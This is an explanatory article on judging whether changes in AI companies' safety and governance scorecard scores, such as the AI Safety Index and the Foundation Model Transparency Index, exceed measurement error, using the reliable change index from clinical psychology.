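# Telling real change from measurement error in the safety and governance scores of AI companies

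## How AI companies' safety practices are turned into scores

Several non-profit and academic groups publish scores for how AI companies handle safety and governance. Each group chooses criteria, gathers evidence about each company (mostly documents the company itself has published), grades the evidence and combines the grades into one number, the composite score. It repeats the process some months later, and each published round is called an edition. News coverage of a new edition tends to treat differences from the last one as progress or decline.

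The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lowered OpenAI's grade from C+ in December 2025 to C in July 2026 and marked the change with a downward arrow. The underlying score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that, in the same edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The retreat in the Axios title refers to the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. That finding is easier to interpret than a lower grade, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new policies.

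Calling OpenAI's C a decline requires knowing how much its score could have moved without any change at the company. Experts who graded the same evidence twice would probably give somewhat different marks, and a different group of experts would differ more. It also requires knowing whether the December and July scores measured the same thing, since the institute added indicators and changed part of its panel in between. Even a real fall of 0.03 points might be too small to matter.

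Clinical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A patient's score on a depression or pain questionnaire can change between visits even when the patient's condition does not. Researchers therefore test for reliable change by comparing the difference between two scores with the difference that measurement error alone would produce. They also estimate the minimal important difference, which is the smallest change that matters to the people who rely on the score. No published study appears to have applied either method to the scorecards of AI companies. Both methods require knowing something about how a score is produced, and the process differs considerably among the three main indices.

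### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from advanced technology, especially AI. The fourth edition of its index, dated July 2026, covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and China's Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. It has 37 indicators, each a single question or criterion (an "item" in psychometrics). They fall into six domains: Risk Assessment (six indicators), Current Harms (nine), Information Sharing (ten), Safety Frameworks (four), Existential Safety (four), and Governance and Accountability (four).

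The indicators vary widely. One records whether a company has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is a matter of fact. Several use results from public safety benchmarks. Others require a lot of judgement, such as the one on whether a company has a credible and detailed strategy against catastrophic and existential risks.

Future of Life Institute staff compile the evidence into grading sheets, one set for each domain. For the July 2026 edition they drew on model cards (the documentation that accompanies a model), research papers, company policies, benchmark results and investigative journalism, with a cut-off of June 3, 2026. They also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, and five replied. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

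A panel of seven outside experts then grades the companies. A coder is any person or AI model that assigns a score from evidence, and the AI Safety Index calls its coders reviewers. Each reviewer gives every company one letter grade for each domain within their expertise, using a scale that describes absolute standards of performance. The 37 indicators organise the evidence but do not get individual scores. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator should count, because the institute sets no weights within a domain. The letters become numbers on the American grade-point scale, with 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A−, 3.3 for a B+ and so on down to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' numbers within each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the composite.

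Because the domains have equal weights but different numbers of indicators, the indicators have unequal weights. If a reviewer treated all the indicators in a domain alike, each of the four in Safety Frameworks would make up one twenty-fourth of the composite score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing one sixtieth. The institute doesn't publish indicator weights, and reviewers may weigh the evidence quite differently.

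The published overall grades are consistent with giving each company the highest letter whose value its composite score reaches. A C+ begins at 2.3, so a score of 2.31 earned one and 2.28 did not. Letters also hide information at the domain level. OpenAI's six domain grades in July were C+, C, C+, D+, C and B−. Converted to numbers, they average 2.10, below its actual composite of 2.28. Rounding down each domain score in the same way would produce such a gap.

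The table gives the composite scores for the July 2026 edition and the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
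| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) |
| Mistral | not included | 0.33 (F) |

Two smaller editions came before these. The Future of Life Institute dates the first to November 2024, when seven reviewers graded six companies, and the second to July 2025, when six reviewers graded seven companies. As of December 2, 2026, the Summer 2026 edition was still the newest on the institute's homepage.

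### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers what companies disclose about their foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models on which developers build other products). A company can therefore score well by being open about practices that a safety reviewer would mark down.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of the indicators, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as training data, computing power and labour; 30 concern the model itself and its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 concern its use and effects after release. Each indicator is worth one point, with no partial credit, and the composite score is the total. A company that names its computing provider, as nine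 of the 13 did, earns one point for it, the same as a company that publishes code and prompts for reproducing its risk evaluations.

The scores are based on evidence about one flagship model per company. Seven companies wrote their own reports, addressing each indicator in turn. For the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the team searched public sources while an AI agent searched the same kinds of sources in parallel. Two team members then scored every indicator for every company, and the companies could respond before the scores became final. Each of the 1,300 scoring decisions has a written justification, so readers can trace a change in a company's total to particular points, which nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can do with its reviewers' grades.

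| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives IBM the highest score. AI21 Labs scored 66, up from 25 in 2023, DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Among companies with a 2024 score, Writer and IBM gained points, while Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The team had rewritten most of the indicators since 2024, keeping only nine unchanged, so these differences combine changes in the companies' transparency with changes in the indicators, and the two will need to be separated.

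### SaferAI's ratings of company frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, looks only at a company's "framework", its published policy on how it will manage severe risks from its most advanced models. Companies call these documents by various names, such as "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework", and many date from pledges made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A coder gives each criterion a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention the subject, 50% that it covers the subject moderately with important gaps, and 100% that it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments such as "we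 will" score higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider".

SaferAI weights the criteria by how important it judges them to be and combines them into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49% on these, which average to 34%, the highest composite of the twelve companies. Stelling and colleagues excluded model cards and research papers, partly because companies publish such different amounts of material, and partly because a paper may describe something a company did once and then gave up.

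Five companies' composites from SaferAI's July 2025 release can be set beside those in the later paper:

| Company | July 2025 release | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% |

The other seven companies in the paper scored 24% (G42), 18% (Microsoft and Amazon), 16% (NVIDIA), 11% (Magic), 10% (Naver) and 8% (Cohere). The July 2025 release already used 65 criteria and a percentage scale, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI's first ratings, which Chow (2024) reported in October 2024 in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, are not directly comparable with these scores. They were grades out of five, according to SaferAI's post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, and they covered all of a company's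 public documents. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

A fourth scorecard, AI Lab Watch, is a project of the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who last updated it in September 2025. It covers safety practices well beyond frameworks, and this broader scope affects its scores. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI scores Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since Meta's framework contains more of these than Google DeepMind's, which relies more on discretionary phrasing.

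The scorecards are also not fully independent of one another. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence in the Safety Frameworks domain, but the Index's own reviewers assign the grades. In the Existential Safety domain, the Index also draws on AI Lab Watch's tracking of safety research. If scores on two of these scorecards rise or fall together, shared inputs may be part of the reason.

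### True scores, measurement error and reliability

Each of these procedures yields one score per company per edition. Classical test theory, the standard starting point in psychometrics, treats such a score as the sum of two parts:

observed score = true score + measurement error

A company's true score is the average it would get if coders scored the same practices many times by the same method. Measurement error is the difference between the score the company received and its true score.

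An imaginary company has a true score of 2.00 on the grade-point scale. Five panels of equally qualified experts grade the same evidence and give it 2.15, 1.90, 2.05, 1.80 and 2.10. Their errors are +0.15, −0.10, +0.05, −0.20 and +0.10, which sum to zero. But a real index convenes only one panel per edition. If the first panel graded the company this year and the second graded it next year, its score would fall by a quarter of a point, from a C to a C−, even though the company had changed nothing.

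The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the error in one score, in the score's units. For the invented company it is 0.13, the square root of the average squared error. When errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of observed scores lie within one standard error of the true score.

Reliability puts the same error in proportion to the differences between companies. It is the share of the variation between companies' scores that comes from their true scores, and it runs from 0 to 1:

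reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

Suppose the panels also grade a varied group of companies whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.80, with the same standard error of 0.13 for each company. The variance of the true scores is 0.64 and the variance of the errors is 0.017, so reliability is 0.64 ÷ 0.657, or 0.97. Now let the panels grade only companies that resemble one another, with true scores that have a standard deviation of 0.20. The panels are as careful as before and their errors are no larger, yet reliability drops to 0.70. A high reliability can mean little more than that the index includes some very good companies and some very bad ones. For judging a change in one company's score, the standard error is the more useful figure, and it follows from the other two quantities:

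standard error of measurement = standard deviation of observed scores × √(1 − reliability)

The nine composite scores in the July 2026 AI Safety Index have a standard deviation of about 0.85. Outsiders cannot estimate the scores' reliability directly because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. For illustration, a reliability of 0.90 would give a standard error of measurement of about 0.27 points, and a reliability of 0.97 would give about 0.15.

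The definition of a true score doesn't specify what should vary when coders score a company "many times". If only the coders change, the error consists of their disagreements. If each scoring also involves a new search for evidence, the error includes differences in what the searches find, which can be large. In the Transparency Index's parallel searches, the AI agent found additional relevant information on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the human team did so on eight. A reliability estimate based on coders who all read the same file would omit this source of error.

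The errors discussed so far are random, raising some companies' scores and lowering others', but errors can also shift every score in the same direction. Suppose an index has five reviewers who each grade every domain, and a new reviewer replaces one of them and grades every company one full point lower than their predecessor did. Every composite falls by 0.2, so every company appears to have declined. The ranking and the reliability within the edition stay the same, because subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the variation between companies. Averaging over companies reduces random error. With nine companies and a standard error of 0.13, the error in the average is only about 0.04. But averaging doesn't reduce the shift of 0.2. Stricter indicators or a less forgiving rule for missing evidence could also lower scores across the index, though probably not by the same amount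 for every company.

Under these definitions, a flaw that recurs in every scoring is part of the true score, not measurement error. Stelling and colleagues note that a company with strong internal practices might score below one with weaker practices and clearer documentation. Repeating the scoring would not correct that. A true score can also change for reasons that have little to do with safety. If a company wrote down a practice it had followed for years, it would gain points from SaferAI, and its true score would rise. Companies can also fail to do what they have committed to in writing. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card.

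## Reliable change: how large a difference must be to exceed measurement error

The imaginary company's score fell from 2.15 to 1.90 when only the panel changed. The reliable change index divides an observed change by the typical difference that this kind of error would produce between two scores.

### Deriving the index

Suppose a scorecard rates companies from 0 to 100, and the observed scores have a standard deviation of 20 and a reliability of 0.91. The standard error of measurement is

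20 × √(1 − 0.91) = 20 × 0.3 = 6 points

A change is the difference between two scores, and both contain error. If a company's first score is 6 points too high and its second 6 points too low, the company appears to fall by 12 points without changing at all. If both scores are 6 points too high, the errors cancel. When the two errors are independent, their variances add. Here that makes 36 + 36 = 72, so the standard error of the difference is √72, or 8.49 points. In general:

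standard error of the difference = √2 × standard error of measurement

reliable change index = (second score − first score) ÷ standard error of the difference

One company on this scorecard rises from 48 to 60, for an index of 12 ÷ 8.49 = 1.41, and another rises from 48 to 66, for an index of 18 ÷ 8.49 = 2.12. If errors follow a bell curve, a company whose true score hasn't changed will get an index beyond ±1.96 only 5% of the time. Researchers conventionally treat anything beyond ±1.96 as reliable change, so only the 18-point rise qualifies.

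The smallest detectable change puts the same test in the units of the score:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

The threshold for reliable change is 16.6 points for this scorecard. For the imaginary panels, whose standard error of measurement was 0.13, it is 0.36 grade points, so measurement error could easily produce a fall of 0.25. Clinical papers often use the name "reliable change index" for both the score for an individual case and the threshold for the measure. Blampied (2022) distinguishes the two in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*.

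The factor of √2 is correct only if the two errors are independent. If the same coders grade both editions and are a little too generous to the same company each time, part of the error repeats and cancels when the scores are subtracted. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the standard error of the difference on the invented scorecard would be 6 points instead of 8.49, and the smallest detectable change would be 11.8 points.

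### Origins in psychotherapy research

Neil Jacobson, William Follette and Dirk Revenstorf proposed the index in 1984, when psychotherapy trials mostly compared the average scores of treated and untreated groups. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, used an obesity treatment to show the weakness of that approach. Suppose treated patients lose two pounds on average and untreated patients lose none. The standardised effect can be large if weight loss varies little within each group, even though two pounds is a trivial loss. Group averages also don't show which patients got better and which got worse.

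Their alternative classified each patient separately, using two conditions. The patient's score had to end in a range more typical of healthy people than of patients, and the change had to be larger than measurement error would readily produce. The reliable change index tests the second condition.

The 1984 formula mistakenly left out the √2, so it divided the change by the error of a single score. On the invented scorecard, that mistake would lower the threshold from 16.6 points to 11.8, and about 17% of unchanged companies would appear to have changed, instead of 5%. Larry Christensen and Jorge Mendoza published the correction in 1986, and the original authors accepted it that year, according to *Reliable Change Index (RCI)*, a glossary entry on the psychotherapy research website PSYCTC.

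Most researchers now cite Jacobson and Truax, whose paper includes the corrected formula. In their worked example, a test with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80 has a standard error of the difference of 4.74. A patient who moves from 32.5 to 47.5 has an index of 3.16. In *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices*, Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues (2023) counted 6,843 citations of Jacobson and Truax's paper by December 2022.

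### The dispute over the standard error

Jacobson and Truax used only the standard deviation of the first round of scores. Researchers with a second round can also include its standard deviation, but they have disagreed about how. The table applies three versions of the calculation to the invented scorecard. SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations in the two rounds, and r is the reliability, still 0.91.

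| Version | Standard error of the difference | Threshold if SDs are 20 and 20 | Threshold if SDs are 20 and 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson and Truax | √(2 × SD₁² × (1 − r)) | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Maassen | √((SD₁² + SD₂²) × (1 − r)) | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| Temkin | √(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂) | 16.6 | 18.2 |

All three versions give the same result when the standard deviation of the scores stays the same. When it falls from 20 to 14, a change of 16 points is reliable only under Maassen's version, and a change of 17 points is reliable under every version except Temkin's. The last two expressions differ under the square root by r × (SD₁ − SD₂)², so their results diverge more as the gap between the two standard deviations grows.

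The argument concerned practice effects, which are gains from having taken a test before. If some people gain more than others, the spread of scores can change. Maassen (2004), in *The standard error in the Jacobson and Truax Reliable Change Index*, argued on theoretical grounds for the second version in the table, which treats a person's own practice effect as real change and keeps it out of the error. Temkin (2004), in *Standard error in the Jacobson and Truax Reliable Change Index*, replied that nobody can observe an individual's practice effect separately from the change they are trying to detect, so its variation from person to person has to count as error. Her version equals the standard deviation of the changes in a group of people whose condition is stable.

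Temkin tested both versions on simulated people who had not changed, using figures from a timed test whose standard deviation had dropped from 0.49 to 0.33. She set the threshold so that 10% of them should exceed it by chance. Her version flagged 104 people out of 1,000, and Maassen's flagged 175. Hinton-Bayre (2004) compared the two on real data from 43 young athletes who took three tests twice, one to two weeks apart. On two tests, the versions flagged the same number of athletes. On the third, where the standard deviations differed most, Temkin's flagged five and Maassen's flagged seven. Hinton-Bayre concluded that the practical difference would usually be negligible.

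Temkin's simulation gives good reason to use her version when the spread has changed, but only with data from a stable group. Using it on companies that may really have improved or declined would count any real change as error and set the threshold too high.

### Which reliability belongs in the formula

The choice of reliability coefficient can matter more than the choice of standard error, because each coefficient counts different things as error.

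Internal consistency, which researchers usually measure with Cronbach's alpha, needs only one round of scoring. It is high when people who score well on one item tend to score well on the others. A second PSYCTC page, *Reliable and clinically significant change*, recommends alpha because retesting also picks up real changes in people. Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues object that alpha is usually higher than the test-retest correlation, so using it makes the threshold too low. They simulated people who had not changed and used a cut-off of ±1.65, which 10% should exceed by chance. In one condition, with bell-shaped scores and a retest correlation of 0.80, an index based on alpha flagged 30% as changed.

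The published false-positive rate is probably too high. The simulated items in this condition imply an alpha of about 0.85, and the standard formula then gives a false-positive rate of about 15%. Leaving the √2 out of the formula gives 31%, which is close to the published figure. Still, even a rate of 15% is 1.5 times what it should be.

Alpha is also a poor fit for company scorecards. The items in a depression questionnaire are meant to measure much the same thing, so inconsistency between them is a reasonable sign of error, but a scorecard deliberately covers different practices. A company could have excellent incident reporting and no whistleblowing policy, and alpha would count that difference as error. Alpha also would not reveal that a coder had scored one company too generously on every indicator, since this makes the indicators look more consistent.

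Retest reliability is the correlation between two rounds of scores from the same cases, so it is affected by real change between rounds as well as by measurement error. The supplement to McAleavey's critique of the index (2023) simulates the effect on the threshold for reliable change. When true scores had a standard deviation of 10 and errors had a standard deviation of 5, the correct threshold was 13.8 points. When people's true scores also shifted between the two tests, typically by 5 points, the threshold estimated from retest reliability rose to 16.2. For a more precise test, whose errors had a standard deviation of 2, the same shifts raised the threshold from 5.5 to 10.4. Two editions of a scorecard published seven months apart would therefore make a poor retest, because the companies may have changed in between.

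Agreement between coders is closer to what a scorecard needs. If two panels independently grade the same file of evidence, changes in the companies cannot explain differences between their scores. The coefficient has to refer to the average of a whole panel, since that is the published score. It should also reflect differences in strictness if the panel might change. An ordinary correlation does not, because it would still be perfect if one panel gave every company 10 points less than the other. Blampied notes this weakness and reports that methodologists prefer the intraclass correlation for rating scales. Some forms of it count a constant difference as disagreement. Even a good measure of agreement leaves out differences that a fresh search for evidence could introduce, so a threshold based on it will probably be too low.

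Whichever reliability coefficient researchers choose, they should calculate it from the same cases as the standard deviation. Temkin warned against combining a published reliability with the standard deviation of a different sample. *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)* (Evans, 2025) illustrates the problem with simulated people who had not changed. Their scores had a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.80, which put the threshold for reliable change at 1.24. Removing the lowest-scoring quarter and the highest-scoring tenth cut the standard deviation to about 0.53. A threshold calculated from the new standard deviation and the old reliability wrongly flagged 28% of the remaining people as changed, compared with 4% for the original threshold.

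The outdated reliability figure seems to explain the 28% better than Evans's suggestion that the trimmed scores no longer followed a bell curve. Removing the extreme scorers reduced the true differences between people but barely reduced the errors, so reliability fell. A scorecard that dropped its weakest companies but kept using an old reliability figure would have the same problem.

Clinical researchers have not settled on one way to assess reliable change. The preprint *Inconsistent Application of the Reliable Change Index in Clinical Psychology Trials* reviewed 226 trials published between 2020 and 2023. Only 29 formally assessed reliable change, and they used at least seven methods, five of which were different readings of the same 1991 formula. On example data, the resulting thresholds differed by 7% to 79%. An organisation that reported reliable changes in company scores would need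 to publish the formula and standard deviation it used, and the source of its reliability figure.

### Regression to the mean, practice effects and unequal errors

A company with an unusually high score has probably had some luck. If it doesn't change, its next score will on average be lower, a tendency called regression to the mean. Jacobson and Truax give a formula for estimating the true score:

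estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × mean score

If the mean on the invented scorecard is 40, a company that scores 80 has an estimated true score of 0.91 × 80 + 0.09 × 40 = 76.4. The best guess is that its next score will be 3.6 points lower. The standard index assumes an expected change of zero, so it flags declines too often among high scorers and improvements too often among low scorers.

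Some researchers deal with this by predicting the second score from the first and testing how far the actual score is from the prediction. For the company at 80, the prediction is 76.4 and its standard error is 20 × √(1 − 0.91²) = 8.29. To count as changed, the company would have to fall by 19.9 points or rise by 12.7, instead of moving 16.6 points in either direction. When Hinton-Bayre tried this method on the athletes, it considerably reduced the error on the test with the strongest regression to the mean, but it flagged about as many athletes as before.

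Another alternative, by Willem Hageman and Willem Arrindell, pulls each person's change towards the group's average change, and does so more strongly when the changes are unreliable. Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues found that it kept false positives to an acceptable level where the standard index did not. Both methods require estimating extra quantities from the data, and those estimates would be rough for a scorecard with about ten companies.

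Practice effects call for a different adjustment. Gordon Chelune and colleagues proposed subtracting the average change in an untreated control group before dividing by the standard error:

adjusted index = (individual's change − control group's average change) ÷ standard error of the difference

If unchanged companies on the invented scorecard gained 5 points on average, the company that rose by 18 would have an adjusted index of (18 − 5) ÷ 8.49 = 1.53, and its rise would no longer count as reliable. *Cognitive Sequelae of Silent Ischemic Lesions Following Carotid Artery Stenting* used this correction for patients who had taken the same cognitive tests before and after treatment. About a third of unchanged patients would exceed its cut-off of ±1.0.

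Companies can have practice effects too. After one edition, a company knows the survey's questions and how coders interpret its answers, so the next time it may describe the same practices in a way that earns a higher score. A control group to correct for this is hard to find. Subtracting the average change of all the companies on a scorecard would remove the practice effect, but also any real improvement they had in common.

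The standard formula also assumes that measurement error is the same for every case. Coders may agree closely about a company with detailed published policies but disagree about one whose practices they must infer from incomplete evidence. Error can also vary with the score itself. Blampied describes newer statistical methods that can estimate error more flexibly, but they suit researchers with large samples. A scorecard could instead publish how much its coders disagreed about each company, although an estimate from five or seven coders would be rough.

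### Changes below the threshold

A company that rises by 12 points on the invented scorecard falls short of the 16.6 threshold, but it may still have improved. The 95% interval around its change runs from a fall of 4.6 points to a rise of 28.6, so the data are compatible with both no change and a very large improvement. Blampied calls such results "indeterminate", which is more accurate than "unchanged".

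The chance of missing a real change can be high. If a company's true score rises by 10 points, the test will detect the rise only about 22% of the time. It will detect a true rise of 16.6 points, equal to the threshold, 50% of the time, and one of about 24 points 80% of the time.

This insensitivity is the main complaint in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index* (McAleavey, 2021), which argues that the index is the best available method in only a few situations and leads to wrong inferences more often than simpler alternatives. The published version (2024) also finds that it is rarely the best method. The supplement gives an example from the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire with a published threshold of 5.2 points. The index would detect a true change of 3 points 21% of the time and one of 5 points 48% of the time.

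Changes that pass the test tend to overstate the true change. When the true change equals the standard error of the difference, the index detects it 17% of the time, and in those cases the observed change is on average about two and a half times the true one. A company whose score has reliably improved could therefore score lower in the next edition without having dropped any of its practices.

One alternative in the supplement is to report the probability that the true change was in the observed direction. For the company that rose by 12 points, this probability is about 92%, assuming rises and falls of every size were equally plausible beforehand. A reader who only wants to know whether the company more likely improved than declined would find this more useful than learning that the change failed the test.

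Other researchers have proposed lower thresholds for "likely change", one of which corresponds to 68% confidence. Terluin (2022), in *Likely change indexes do not always index likely change*, objects that the index gives the probability of seeing a change at least this large if nothing has really changed, not the probability that a real change has occurred. A lower threshold also makes false positives much more likely when a scorecard covers several companies. If nine companies all stayed the same and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would exceed the threshold is 37% with the usual threshold and 97% with the 68% threshold.

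Blampied defends the index as simpler and more popular than its alternatives, and notes that more complicated methods often give similar results. He also accepts more lenient thresholds in some settings and says that nobody should make a decision about a client on the index alone. McAleavey's criticism is strongest when people treat the index as a verdict on whether change occurred. It is weaker when they use the index to check whether error could have produced the movement behind a headline about a company's progress or decline. The usual threshold is reasonable for this check, as long as people report any smaller movement as indeterminate.

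### From patients to companies

The arithmetic also works when the cases are not people. Blampied says a case can be a company or an organisation. The main obstacle is getting a trustworthy estimate of the measurement error.

Temkin's estimates came from people with no reason to change, such as friends of patients with head injuries and patients with injuries elsewhere on the body. AI companies have no obvious equivalent. They release models and revise policies throughout the year, and nobody can identify in advance a group whose safety practices will stay fixed. Having a second panel grade the original evidence would avoid this problem, because that evidence stays the same.

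Small sample sizes are a harder problem to solve. The preprint *Improving the Reliability of the Reliable Change Index* reports simulations in which thresholds began to have excessive error when samples had fewer than 30 people, and only samples above 100 comfortably avoided it. The scorecards described earlier cover nine to 13 companies. If ten companies on the invented scorecard yielded a correlation of 0.91 between two panels, the 95% interval for the underlying correlation would run from about 0.66 to 0.98. With the standard deviation held at 20, the smallest detectable change could be from 8 to 32 points.

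Even a small increase in an already high reliability can lower the threshold considerably, as on the same scorecard, where going from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers it from 17.5 points to 12.4. Hinton-Bayre suggests a minimum reliability of 0.90 for decisions about individuals and considers thresholds based on reliabilities below 0.70 often too wide to be useful. At 0.70, the threshold on the invented scorecard would be 30 points.

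Scorecards can avoid part of the problem by estimating the error directly from repeated scores, without calculating a reliability first:

standard error of measurement = √(sum of squared differences between the two scores ÷ (2 × number of cases))

The supplement gives an example of measuring eight children's heights twice on the same day. The two measurements match for four children and differ by 1 cm for the other four. The squared differences add up to 4, so the estimated error is √(4 ÷ (2 × 8)) = 0.5 cm. This estimate does not depend on whether the class includes very tall or very short children. Likewise, adding a very weak company to a scorecard would not by itself change the estimated error for the others.

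The direct estimate still needs enough data. If two panels scored ten companies and the standard error of measurement was 6 points, the 95% interval for the smallest detectable change would run from about 12 to 29 points. A third panel would narrow it to between 13 and 24. Both intervals assume that errors are independent, bell-shaped and of the same typical size for every company.

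## Which movements in the AI Safety Index exceed plausible error

Although the Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' grades confidential, outsiders can run the reliable change calculation in reverse. They can use the size of a change to work out how reliable the scores would have to be for that change to pass the test, and then judge whether that reliability is plausible.

### The reliability each change would need

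The eight companies in both editions had December scores with a standard deviation of 0.68. If errors in the two editions are independent, bell-shaped and of the same typical size for every company:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × 0.68 × √(1 − reliability) = 1.89 × √(1 − reliability)

This comes to 0.60 grade points at a reliability of 0.90, 0.42 at 0.95 and 0.19 at 0.99. Solving for reliability gives:

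reliability needed = 1 − (change ÷ 1.89)²

The table applies this to each company. The institute publishes no margin of error, so the last two columns are not its figures.

| Company | Change, December 2025 to July 2026 | Reliability needed | Largest standard error of measurement at which the change passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −0.01 | above 0.9999 | 0.004 |
| OpenAI | −0.03 | 0.9997 | 0.01 |
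| Google DeepMind | −0.07 | 0.999 | 0.03 |
| Alibaba Cloud | −0.11 | 0.997 | 0.04 |
| Meta | +0.22 | 0.986 | 0.08 |
| Z.ai | −0.24 | 0.984 | 0.09 |
| xAI | −0.52 | 0.924 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek | −0.55 | 0.915 | 0.20 |

At a reliability of 0.90, no company's change exceeds plausible error. At 0.95 the falls at xAI and DeepSeek do, and at 0.99 so do the changes at Z.ai and Meta. The changes at the other four companies would exceed it only at a reliability that a panel of human graders is unlikely to reach. Anthropic's change is so small that rounding matters, since the unrounded fall could be anything from zero to 0.02.

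Other reasonable assumptions would change these figures. The same eight companies' scores were more spread out in July, and using that standard deviation of 0.82 raises the reliability needed to 0.95 for xAI and 0.94 for DeepSeek. But six of July's seven reviewers had also graded in December and may have repeated some of their errors. If the errors in the two editions had a correlation of 0.5, the threshold at a reliability of 0.90 would drop from 0.60 to 0.42, and both falls would exceed it.

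### What reliability is plausible

Expert panels do not always reach a reliability of 0.90. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated AI responses, and the pooled reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.27. The reliability of the three experts' average rating was below 0.60 on every factor. At a reliability of 0.60, the smallest detectable change in the AI Safety Index would be 1.2 grade points, more than twice the largest fall. The index is probably more reliable than that panel because it has more reviewers and its companies differ a great deal, for example in that Anthropic has a detailed safety framework and DeepSeek has none.

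The eight changes also give a rough estimate of the error. If no company's true score changed, all the movement was error. The squared changes add up to 0.697, so the direct formula for two rounds of scores gives a standard error of measurement of √(0.697 ÷ 16), or 0.21. That corresponds to a reliability of about 0.91 and a threshold of 0.58, which neither xAI's change nor DeepSeek's exceeds. If some of the movement was real, the error was probably smaller. With only eight companies, the reliability estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.96.

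Estimating the error from the six companies other than xAI and DeepSeek lowers the threshold to 0.28, about half the size of the two large falls. But excluding those two companies because their scores moved the most makes the error look too small.

The error may also differ between companies. The three leaders all moved by 0.07 or less. If every company had a standard error of 0.21, three given companies would all move that little less than 1% of the time. This overstates the evidence, because the three were picked out after seeing the results, but the error could plausibly be smaller for the leaders because reviewers have much more to read about them. On governance, the Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers diverged over how to treat the lack of evidence on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. If the error does differ in this way, a single threshold would be too high for the leaders and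 too low for companies that disclose little, and DeepSeek's fall would be weaker evidence of decline than its size suggests.

### Letter grades and ranks

The Future of Life Institute's scorecard shows an arrow only when a company's letter grade changes. OpenAI got a downward arrow for losing 0.03 points, while Google DeepMind lost more than twice as much and Alibaba Cloud more than three times as much without getting one. A C+ covers scores from 2.30 to 2.69, so a company could lose 0.39 points without an arrow, but OpenAI would have got one for losing 0.02. The institute's full report also grades OpenAI's 2.28 inconsistently, as a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text of the results.

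Letter grades would often change between editions even if companies' true scores stayed constant. At a reliability of 0.95, the standard error of measurement is 0.15. A company with a constant true score of 2.50, in the middle of the C+ range, would get different letters in two successive editions about 32% of the time. With a true score of 2.30, exactly on the boundary of that range, its letter would change 53% of the time. The July scorecard has five arrows, for OpenAI, Meta, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek, but at this reliability only those for xAI and DeepSeek mark a reliable change.

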